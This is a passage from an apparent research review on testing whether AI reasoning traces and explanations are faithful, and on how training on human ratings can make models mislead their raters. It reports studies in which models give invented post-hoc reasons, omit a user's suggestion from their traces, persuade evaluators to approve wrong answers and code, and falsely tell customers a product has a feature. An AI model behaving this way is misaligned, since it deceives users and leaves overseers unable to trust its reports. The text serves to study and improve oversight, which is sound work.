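A careful reader can sometimes catch a wrong answer by checking the explanation against the question or a source. Checking whether an explanation is faithful is harder, because the reader also needs evidence of what the model does beyond what it wrote. For instance, nothing in the model's written explanation of how it added 36 and 59 showed the method it actually used.

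### What a test of faithfulness needs

An explanation of a model's answer is a claim about what caused it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. A tester can ask about a patient who is younger but otherwise identical. If the prediction stays the same, age was probably not decisive. With a reasoning trace, the tester can also edit the trace, for example by deleting a step and letting the model continue from there. Either test needs a comparison with the unchanged version, because many models give different answers when asked the same question twice.

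If deleting one mention of a fact from the trace doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still have relied on that fact. The trace may mention it again, or the question may also state it.

### Removing one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school math problems. They then deleted one sentence at a time from each trace and had the model rewrite a later sentence, called the target. Write $q$ for the question, $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ for the sentences before the target, and $M$ for the sentence the model writes next. The target depends on sentence $c$ if

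$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. A model rater judged how similar they were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model must calculate his total weekly distance. The trace begins as follows.

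| Sentence in the trace | Option |
|---|---|
| "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | A |
| A restatement of all the numbers in the problem | B |
| A remark about needing the weekly total | |
| "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C |
| "First, let's understand the components here." | D |
| A reminder of how many sprints and sessions there are | |
| "Each sprint is 60 meters." | Target |

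Participants had to choose the option whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw "So first, maybe I should find", the beginning of the sentence the model wrote instead. The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 meters. Deleting B made no real difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, and neither did frequent AI users. Taking longer over a question didn't help either.

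Majority votes were more accurate. The most popular option was correct on 40% of the 50 questions, and also on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed. The paper's abstract gives 42% for the latter, but that must be a mistake, since 10 correct answers would be 40% and 11 would be 44%. The paper calls the consensus a "shared illusion", which is too strong, because if the votes had been unrelated to the right answers, the most popular option would have been correct on at least 40% of the 50 questions less than 2% of the time.

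The average also hides a large difference between the models. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Each figure comes from only about 25 questions, so a different set of questions could have changed both considerably, no matter how many people took part.

A more serious objection is that the test may capture quirks of text generation that overseers don't need to predict. An auditor wants to know why the model answered 540 meters, not why it mentioned the length of a sprint at that point. In a question about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" counted as changing the sentence two places later, because the model switched from dividing by 4 to multiplying by 0.25. In a question about the price of glasses, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see" removed a "Wait, is that right?" 17 sentences later, after the model had already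 found the correct total.

The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, so any change came from the deletion and not from chance. But this also exaggerates small effects. If a model is 51% likely to write one sentence and 49% likely to write another, a trivial deletion can make it write the other one, which may have a quite different meaning. Both models solved all the problems. The study didn't measure whether any deletion changed the final answer, but few probably did because the sums were so easy.

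The objection is mostly right. Someone could understand that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 and still fail this test. But the result is evidence against assuming that each sentence in a trace depends on the earlier ones that seem to support it. An auditor who claims that one sentence led to another needs to test that claim.

### What human faithfulness labels measure

Researchers can instead delete a step and measure how much the model's final answer changes. One such score, for a trace with $T$ steps and a final answer $a$, is

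$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|P(a \mid \text{trace}) - P(a \mid \text{trace without step } i)\Big|.$$

A high score means that the answer depends on the written steps, which should be a sign of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared this score with the labels that Shen and colleagues' two experts had given to the same traces. In random pairs of one trace labeled faithful and one labeled unfaithful, the trace labeled faithful had the higher score only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

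The score can make a faithful trace look unfaithful, because a model that can solve the problem may recover from a missing step, leaving its answer almost unchanged. Angdembay and colleagues think this explains the result. Among traces with correct answers, the average score was 0.23 for those labeled faithful and 0.41 for those labeled unfaithful. But the disagreement between the score and the experts' labels doesn't show that the labels are right, because the experts had no access to the models' internals either.

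The experts had to read the question, the trace and the answer, and decide whether the trace reflected the model's internal reasoning. Their most common reason for labeling a trace "unfaithful" was a skipped step (24%), followed by an explanation that favored the chosen answer and neglected the others (20%). In one example, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. The model correctly explained in its trace that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and so never stood for a phrase. The stated reason for labeling this trace "unfaithful" was that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but such a reversal is hard to find in the text. Even a real reversal wouldn't show whether the model had used the etymology or simply recalled the answer.

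The labels are also closely related to whether the answer was right. In the version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues analyzed, experts labeled 45% of the traces with wrong answers "unfaithful", compared with 14% of those with right answers. Calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful would correctly rank a random pair of traces, one labeled faithful and one unfaithful, 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Only a model rater did better, at 78%, and none of the study's automatic scores did. Models may well invent more of their reasoning on questions they can't answer. But the experts may also have known which answers were wrong and looked harder for faults in those traces, despite instructions to ignore correctness. The labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

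The labels also changed substantially between the version Shen and colleagues described in their paper and the later release, even though agreement between the two experts was high. The share of "unfaithful" labels that were on wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. The number of correct answers labeled "unfaithful" fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of labeled traces grew.

Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than the surface of the text. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using two sets of traces from math problems. In one set, the model had solved the problem unaided. In the other, it had first got the problem wrong, then switched to an answer the user suggested without mentioning the suggestion. The classifier learned to tell the two sets apart. Tested against the experts' labels, it ranked about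 62% of pairs correctly for wrong answers but didn't clearly beat chance for right ones. The same test failed with a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. So the labels may contain a little information about how a model worked, but far too little to serve as an answer key.

The experts' judgments are safest to treat as labels for suspicious-looking reasoning. They could help an auditor choose which traces to investigate, or help train a model rater to find skipped steps and unexplained reversals. But they can't show that a detector of unfaithful reasoning works, because the experts would have missed any invented account that reads well.

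Public ratings of "faithfulness" can be even further from what the word suggests. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the questionnaire's "Faithfulness" item asked whether the reasoning had any major gaps or missing steps. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 got a median rating of 3.3, while summaries of such traces got 4.5. A summary can hardly record the reasoning more fully than the trace it came from, but it is easier to follow.

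### Predicting what the model will do next

People can't observe how a model reached its answer, but they can use its explanation to predict how it will answer a related question. Researchers can then ask the model that question and score the prediction against its answer, which they can't do with a rating of faithfulness. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it supports such predictions.

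Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said it isn't. The explanation was sensible and accurate about Morocco, but misleading about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

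For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, the researchers had language models write ten related questions. Three people then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They had to follow the explanation where it applied and could fill gaps with common sense. If $C$ is the set of questions for which the explanation implied an answer, its precision is the share of those answers that matched the model's own:

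$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{reader's prediction for } x = \text{model's answer to } x].$$

GPT-4's precision was 81% for reasoning traces and 84% for post-hoc explanations. Traces were therefore no better than post-hoc explanations as a guide to its behavior, even though only a trace could have influenced the answer. When the researchers had models defend an answer they had not chosen, precision fell to 38%, so the measure can detect a badly misleading explanation. But they didn't test how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the 84% doesn't show that the explanations helped.

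Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was. They compared four explanations per question, two from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. The correlation between plausibility and precision was .01, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at .39. Noisy measurements weaken correlations but probably don't explain one this close to zero. Even if the precision scores had a reliability of only .2, a true correlation of .5 would have appeared as about .14. For these models, then, choosing the more plausible of two explanations would hardly have helped find the one that better predicted the model's behavior.

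Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer outputs. They split GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and had people check how many of those points appeared in the model's response to a related request. Precision was .81 to .89 for news summaries but only .51 to .59 for medical suggestions. The news scores may be higher partly because the explanations were vague. An explanation that a summary should include the key event will fit almost any summary, and readers would expect the next summary to include the key event even without the explanation.

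To find out whether explanations add anything, researchers have to compare predictions made with and without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models. The questions were mostly predictions from short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Each related question changed at most two details of the profile. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the measure is

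$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, depending on the model. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% would be 30% of the possible improvement, because accuracy could rise by at most 20 points.

An explanation might improve predictions just by helping the predictor think about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues also used explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other models were stronger. The models' own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about their decisions, which is good evidence that not all such explanations are made up afterwards.

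Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle.

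Mayne and colleagues used only AI models as predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people, using 50 of GPT-4's answers with seven related questions each. They report that explanations improved the predictions of both people and model raters. The gain for a stronger model rater was about 15 percentage points, half that of a weaker one. But the questions tested general knowledge, and a good explanation of one answer can supply facts that help someone answer a related question. If GPT-4 also gets that question right, the prediction will be right even if the explanation didn't reflect GPT-4's own reasoning. The study had no equivalent of Mayne and colleagues' comparison with other models' explanations.

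Explanations may help least with unusual behaviors and mistakes, where oversight needs them most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on such cases instead of routine classifications. Across five predictor models, ordinary explanations gave no improvement over the transcript alone. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves better produced explanations that helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes another approach, which rewards a model for writing traces that let a second model predict its answers.

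Successful prediction also doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model's actual method. A reader given the textbook account of 36 + 59 would predict that the model will answer 84 to 47 + 37, and would probably be right, but anyone who knew that the model can add would predict the same. The test can distinguish two accounts of a model's reasoning only on questions where they imply different answers. For addition, those would be sums where carrying digits works and combining a rough total with a last digit fails. This limit may not matter to an auditor who cares only about the model's answers, but it should matter to one who wants to know how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

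### Influences that the text leaves out

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a known influence into models' reasoning to test whether the models would later admit it. In one of 50 requests, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Models normally named Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers added a sentence to the start of the reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave him out. The reason was either hostile (a hatred of humans) or mild (pseudoscientists had misused his name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

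| Model | Still named the expected item (hostile / mild reason) | Later admitted the reason (hostile / mild) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The inserted sentences clearly affected the answers, so traces can influence what a model answers. But the models usually gave another reason afterwards, such as wanting a more diverse list. Readers would have seen the real influence in the trace, but usually not in the post-hoc explanation. The experiment couldn't test whether models are more likely to report reasons they came up with themselves.

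Traces can leave out influences too. Angdembay and colleagues took math problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again, adding that the user thought the answer was a particular option but wasn't sure. The suggested option was always correct. Their set of switched answers contains 255 traces from two models, in which the model switched to the suggested answer and derived it without mentioning the suggestion. They rejected only three other traces because the model acknowledged the suggestion. But not all of the 255 are real omissions. Llama solved 59% of its problems when given them again without a suggestion, so many of the switches could have been luck. Of Llama's 185 traces, 47 came from problems that it also failed on two further attempts without a suggestion. In those cases the suggestion more plausibly made the difference, and a reader couldn't have known that from the trace.

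A trace can also mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this for nine models by reading the probability of the correct answer from their internal activations after each step. They compared this estimate with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two matched on 62% of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, the estimate had stopped changing but the deliberation in the trace continued. Replacing the text of those steps with other text barely changed the models' accuracy.

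The 62% figure is rough because two yes-or-no measures can match about half the time by chance, and a trace that gives its answer only at the end will produce mismatches even if every step reflects the model's actual reasoning. The replacement test is more informative because it suggests that some of the apparent deliberation made no difference to the result. A rater who credited the trace with weighing the alternatives carefully might be rewarding text that didn't affect the answer.

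All these tests of traces depend on the model writing down its reasoning. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

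## What happens when models are trained on these ratings

So far we have discussed ratings of existing explanations. When developers train a model on ratings, the ratings also affect what the model writes next.

### From ratings to a changed model

People can't rate everything that a model writes during training. Developers therefore usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. It assigns each response $y$ a number $r(y)$, and its training adjusts these numbers until the formula

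$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

fits people's choices as well as possible. For example, a response whose reward is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to write responses with higher rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simpler method, best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

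Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what both methods do to any measurable property $g$ of the responses, such as whether they agree with the user. When the pressure $\beta$ towards higher rewards is weak, training changes the average of $g$ by approximately

$$\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

where the covariance is over responses that the model already writes. Whatever tends to come with a higher reward becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. The property does have to vary. If a model already corrects a certain mistake every time, there is nothing for training to select.

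Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, using factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the others. These results don't show how much of the problem came from the raters, since a reward model may also fail to recognize an accurate correction.

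### Choosing the best of 16 explanations

The invented ratings used earlier to explain generalizability theory show what selection does to quality and fluency. Real quality had a variance of .25, the raters' shared liking for fluency .15, and the residual .50 for a single rater. Suppose a model writes 16 explanations for one question, the same $n$ people rate them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in quality is then

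$$1.77 \times \frac{.25}{\sqrt{.40 + .50/n}},$$

and the gain in fluency is the same with .15 in place of .25. The rest of the winner's high rating is luck, because it happened to get generous ratings. All the figures below are in points on the rating scale.

| Raters | Winner's rating above average | From quality | From fluency | From luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | .47 | .28 | .93 |
| 5 | 1.25 | .62 | .37 | .25 |
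| No limit | 1.12 | .70 | .42 | 0 |

Going from one rater to five increases both gains by about a third, but the ratio between them stays at 5 to 3 however many people rate the explanations. Adding raters makes the model improve faster at whatever the ratings reward, but it doesn't fix ratings that reward the wrong things.

A reward model trained on thousands of ratings is probably closest to the last row of the table, though it will also make its own errors, which the table doesn't include.

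The calculation assumes that quality, fluency and the residual are independent, and that 16 explanations of one question differ as much as explanations of different questions do. The residual may also be more harmful than it looks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent annotators erred in a consistent direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Those judgments were about values, so ratings of a proof might be less prone to this problem.

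If fluent explanations also tend to be better, selection improves quality more than the table shows. It could reduce quality only if fluency and quality were negatively correlated and the bias varied more than the quality raters can perceive. That seems unlikely for grade-school arithmetic but could happen with explanations that raters can barely follow.

Stronger optimization may also change the ratio. If quality and fluency are normally distributed, choosing the best of 1,000 explanations would still raise them in a ratio of 5 to 3. But quality may stop improving before fluency does, because even a proof that is already valid can nearly always be made to sound a little more assured. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization a few very highly rewarded responses can dominate the result, and even reverse the direction that the averages would predict. Training can also teach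 a model to write things it would never have produced in 16 attempts.

### More wrong answers approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether training a model on human ratings makes people worse at judging its outputs. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and ten students who knew Python judged the programs, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

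For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students fairly well, since they also relied on a few simple tests. The reward correlated with the students' verdicts at .59, compared with .63 between two students' verdicts.

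| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks, but people approved more of their wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's abstract writes these with a percent sign), a relative increase of about 60%.

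In the first row, people did worse than guessing after the model was trained. Greater trust alone can't explain that, because if half the answers were right, someone who approved every answer would be wrong only half the time. The training must also have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably to the point where the arguments for wrong answers were more convincing.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either.

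This happened partly because training removed flaws that had revealed wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the quotations it invented were more believable. In Park and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, contradictions were the easiest kind to notice. Training also made the programs harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the program from before training passed 58% of the full set of tests and the one from after training passed only 27%, but evaluators caught the error in the earlier program and missed those in the later one.

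### What the trained model was able to learn

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it couldn't have rewarded the model in training for being right. That model could hardly learn to be right either, because it received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

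In a rerun of the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full passage for both models and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The original setup had produced no improvement. In another run with the newer model but without the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages accounted for most of the improvement.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters also lack the time to check a long text. The original paper doesn't mention this and presents its setup as standard practice. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about standard practice. The programming results are stronger, although the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

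But the rerun doesn't show that the effect on people disappears, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. After training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and people might have approved more of those than before. In terms of the calculation above, withholding the passage reduced the quality component of the reward to almost nothing, so training selected almost entirely for persuasiveness. Restoring the passage let training select for quality too, but presumably left the reward for persuasiveness in place.

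The original experiment is probably a poor guide to training on questions that raters can check. It may be a better guide to training on questions they can't check, since a human rater is then in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the passage.

### More assertive models

In rating experiments, Hosking and colleagues showed that crowdworkers miss errors in assertive text. They also looked for signs that training on preferences makes models more assertive. They compared Cohere's Command 52B with Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and found that Llama's responses were more assertive at the same level of rated quality.

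This is tentative, as they acknowledge, because the two models differed in size, training data and other ways. Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, though by a different method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using preferences versus not using them. Still, Command's responses got good ratings with a more modest tone, which suggests that assertiveness and rated quality can vary separately. The same study gives a reason to expect that training on overall ratings would do little for accuracy, since a factual error lowered a response's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

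*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same model, which is a better test. A shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B had to tell customers about a product feature they wanted. The table shows how often it said the product had the feature, before and after training to increase customers' immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
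| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed less than its claims did, which suggests that the model stopped reporting the facts more than it lost track of them. The size of the effect may not carry over to ratings of explanations, because a model classified the claims and because pleasing a customer is a different goal from satisfying a rater whose job is to check an explanation. But the direction is what one would expect when raters don't know the truth.

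### Explanations that leave out the real reason

Training can also make an explanation less faithful without changing the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to fill in a pronoun in sentences that mentioned a profession. They told it to explain its choice and not to rely on gender stereotypes. A reward model then picked the best of 16 responses.

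Selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 57% to 72%. When the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person", the share stayed close to 50%, so the profession was influencing the answers. But the share of explanations that mentioned this influence rose only from 23% to 30%.

In a second test, the model had to solve algebra problems without looking at solutions included in its instructions. A reward model gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the solutions and lower scores to correct answers that admitted using them. That is a reasonable way for a grader that sees only the text to enforce the rule, but it rewards the model for hiding its use of the solutions. A human rater who read only the text would create the same incentive.

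Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model more evidence. They removed the forbidden information and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the information. In the pronoun task, training on one reward model's unaided preferences raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 14% to 21%. With the added evidence, the share ended at 11% or 12%, depending on the rule for adding the sentence. The results for algebra were much less clear, and one version of the rule didn't help there. The method requires researchers to know in advance which influence to remove.

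### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing the better of two responses, so researchers can check whether those reasons match people's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split experts' written reasons into separate points, and another model to match these one to one with the points a reward model made. They define the reward model's "rationale consistency" as the share of the experts' points that it also made.

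In one example, experts compared two sets of advertisements that had to stay under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner as the experts but made none of their four points. It praised the winner's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. The larger o3 checked the length and made three of the four points. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

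When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing the same winner as people, its rationale consistency fell from .25 to .21. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training seems to have favored simpler cues over careful checking because they led to the same verdicts often enough.

Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so that a correct verdict with entirely wrong reasons received no reward. Rationale consistency rose to .37. Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They then used the reward model trained with the combined method to train another model, which scored 69% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62% after training with the verdict-only reward model. On a set of hard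 prompts the scores were 21% and 19%, a difference within the margin of error.

This is encouraging, but on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, rationale consistency rose only from .24 to .25, so most of the improvement may be specific to the kind of data used in training. Training also uses the experts' reasons as the standard of correctness, so a reward model gets no credit for identifying a flaw they missed. It loses some credit if it lists that flaw first, because the reward depends on the order of the points. The study didn't test whether people approved fewer wrong answers from the final model.

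It may also be possible to look for a reward model's shortcuts directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that learns to explain a reward model's preferences by testing how its scores change when the text changes. Correcting the biases it found made reward models harder to exploit while largely preserving their general accuracy.

### Verified answers, experts and assistance

Rewarding verified answers instead of human approval removes much of the pressure to persuade. Wen and colleagues tried this in both of their tasks. The models became more accurate, and false approvals rose far less than they had with the imperfect rewards. But the explanations in the reading task didn't become convincing and often left people unsure, because the reward didn't depend on them. A model also gets the full reward for a right answer when its explanation contains a false step. And developers can't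 use this method for the many questions whose answers they can't verify.

It is less clear whether expert raters would prevent the effect. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't vary their evaluators' skill. In principle, experts should help by changing what the ratings reflect. If their ratings had a quality component of .35 and a fluency component of .05, with the same residual as before, choosing the best of 16 explanations with a single expert would gain .65 in quality and .09 in fluency. Both figures are better than those for five of the original raters. This depends entirely on the experts being better at detecting differences in quality. The ratings of an expert who has only three minutes, or who finds the material too difficult, may have much the same components as everyone else's.

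Assistance can help if it gives raters information they didn't have. *RLHS* (2025) compared two shopping assistants, one trained on immediate satisfaction and the other on ratings that took later consequences into account. People were marginally more satisfied with the first at the time, but their satisfaction dropped significantly once they learned how their decision had turned out. At that point, they gave the second significantly higher ratings. The sentence Ferreira and colleagues added worked similarly, by supplying evidence that the explanation left out.

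A model can also learn to exploit assistance once it becomes part of the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a response agrees with a user's mistake, which requires an automatic detector of agreement. They warn that a model trained against such a detector could learn to exploit its errors, for instance by endorsing the mistake so subtly that the detector counts the response as neutral.

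## Rating designs for training and for audit

Researchers have tested most parts of a good rating design separately, some on AI explanations and others only on students' work or translations. That the parts would work together is an inference, since parts that work alone may interfere with each other. Developers and auditors need different designs. A developer mainly has to keep biases that raters share out of the reward, while an auditor has to combine hundreds of verdicts into one estimate for a model and work out how far off it could be.

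### A design for training

Suppose a developer wants to reward a model for valid steps in its explanations of physics problems. The evidence in the table is only about whether each practice improves ratings or reveals their flaws. The idea that any of these practices also produces a better model after training is an inference.

| What the developer does | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asks a question that raters can check | Tested on AI explanations |
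| Has each rater judge one criterion | Tested only in education |
| Gets several ratings of an explanation | Tested in education and in one study of AI reasoning traces |
| Overlaps the raters' assignments | Tested on AI-written summaries, not on explanations |
| Mixes in reference-scored responses | Tested only in education |
| Compares versions that differ only in style | Tested only in education |

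A checkable question might be "Does any step fail to follow from the earlier ones, and if so, which is the first?" Yeadon and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong, so a second person should check the marked step. A confirmed objection should count even if every other rater missed the flaw.

If the developer also wants to reward clarity, other people should judge it, because separate raters for each trait reduced halo in essay scoring.

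Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters for each AI output. Several raters can be more accurate than one, as majority votes were in the study that asked people which sentence of a trace affected a later one. But a developer could instead spend the money on rating more explanations. In the invented example from earlier, choosing the best of 16 explanations with five ratings each improves quality by 0.62 points, while using the same 80 ratings to choose the best of 80 explanations improves it by 0.64. The stronger reason for getting several ratings is that single ratings don't show how much raters disagree. A developer could therefore get several ratings for a sample of explanations and one for each of the rest.

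When raters score some of the same explanations, the developer can distinguish a harsh rater from a bad batch. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, used a rotation for seven professional translators who evaluated machine translations into German. They divided the documents into seven groups and assigned the first to translators A, B and C, the next to B, C and D, and so on round to G, A and B. Each translator shared documents with four others, which linked all seven directly or indirectly. ETS also recommends assigning responses at random and telling raters as little as possible about the source of each response. For explanations, that would mean hiding which version of the model wrote them, since a rater who expects the newest version to be better may score it higher.

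The reference-scored responses should include both sound and flawed explanations from the latest version of the model.

### Measuring a shared preference for style

Reference scores can miss a bias that everyone shares. To measure it, the developer needs versions of an explanation that differ in style but not in content. Exam researchers have made such versions of students' answers. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, started with 40 scripts from a physical education exam and studied four features: neatness, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and blank answers. For every feature except handwriting, a volunteer copied each script out twice, once faithfully and once with only the chosen feature changed, so both copies were in the same handwriting. The exam's manager confirmed that the changes to neatness and spelling shouldn't affect the mark.

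They built on a 2009 experiment by Tom Bramley, an assessment researcher at Cambridge, who made two versions of each of 40 chemistry scripts. Judges ranked the scripts, and Bramley compared the ranks of each pair. The quality of the English made little difference. Scripts with blank answers ranked lower than scripts with wrong answers, by the equivalent of about two marks, although neither kind of answer earns marks. That difference wasn't statistically significant. If it is real, raters of AI explanations might similarly prefer a false justification to an admission that a step is missing, and it would be bad to reward false justifications.

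A developer could make a plain and a polished version of 200 explanations and have a different rater score each version. With the invented variance components of .10 for raters and .50 for the residual, the average difference between versions would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times (.10 + .50)}{200}} = .08.$$

A shared preference for polish worth 0.3 points would be easy to detect with these 400 ratings. This assumes many raters and a preference that is about equally strong for every explanation.

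How to correct the bias is less clear. The developer could add the pairs to the reward model's training data as ties, so that it learns to give both versions the same reward. Or the developer could rewrite every explanation in the same plain style before anyone rates it, though the rewriting might repair a flaw or hide one. Both ideas are inferences, and neither suits ratings of clarity, where better wording may deserve a higher score. A model in training may also develop kinds of polish that the pairs don't cover, so the developer would have to make new pairs from its recent explanations.

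### Choosing the better of two explanations

Developers often ask raters which of two responses is better instead of asking for a score. Education researchers, who call this comparative judgement, use many such choices to place students' work on a scale. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as the reward models described earlier. Researchers have also used comparative judgement to assess mathematical proofs and teachers' explanations.

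Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. They calculated reliability in two ways. Scale separation reliability is

$$\frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2},$$

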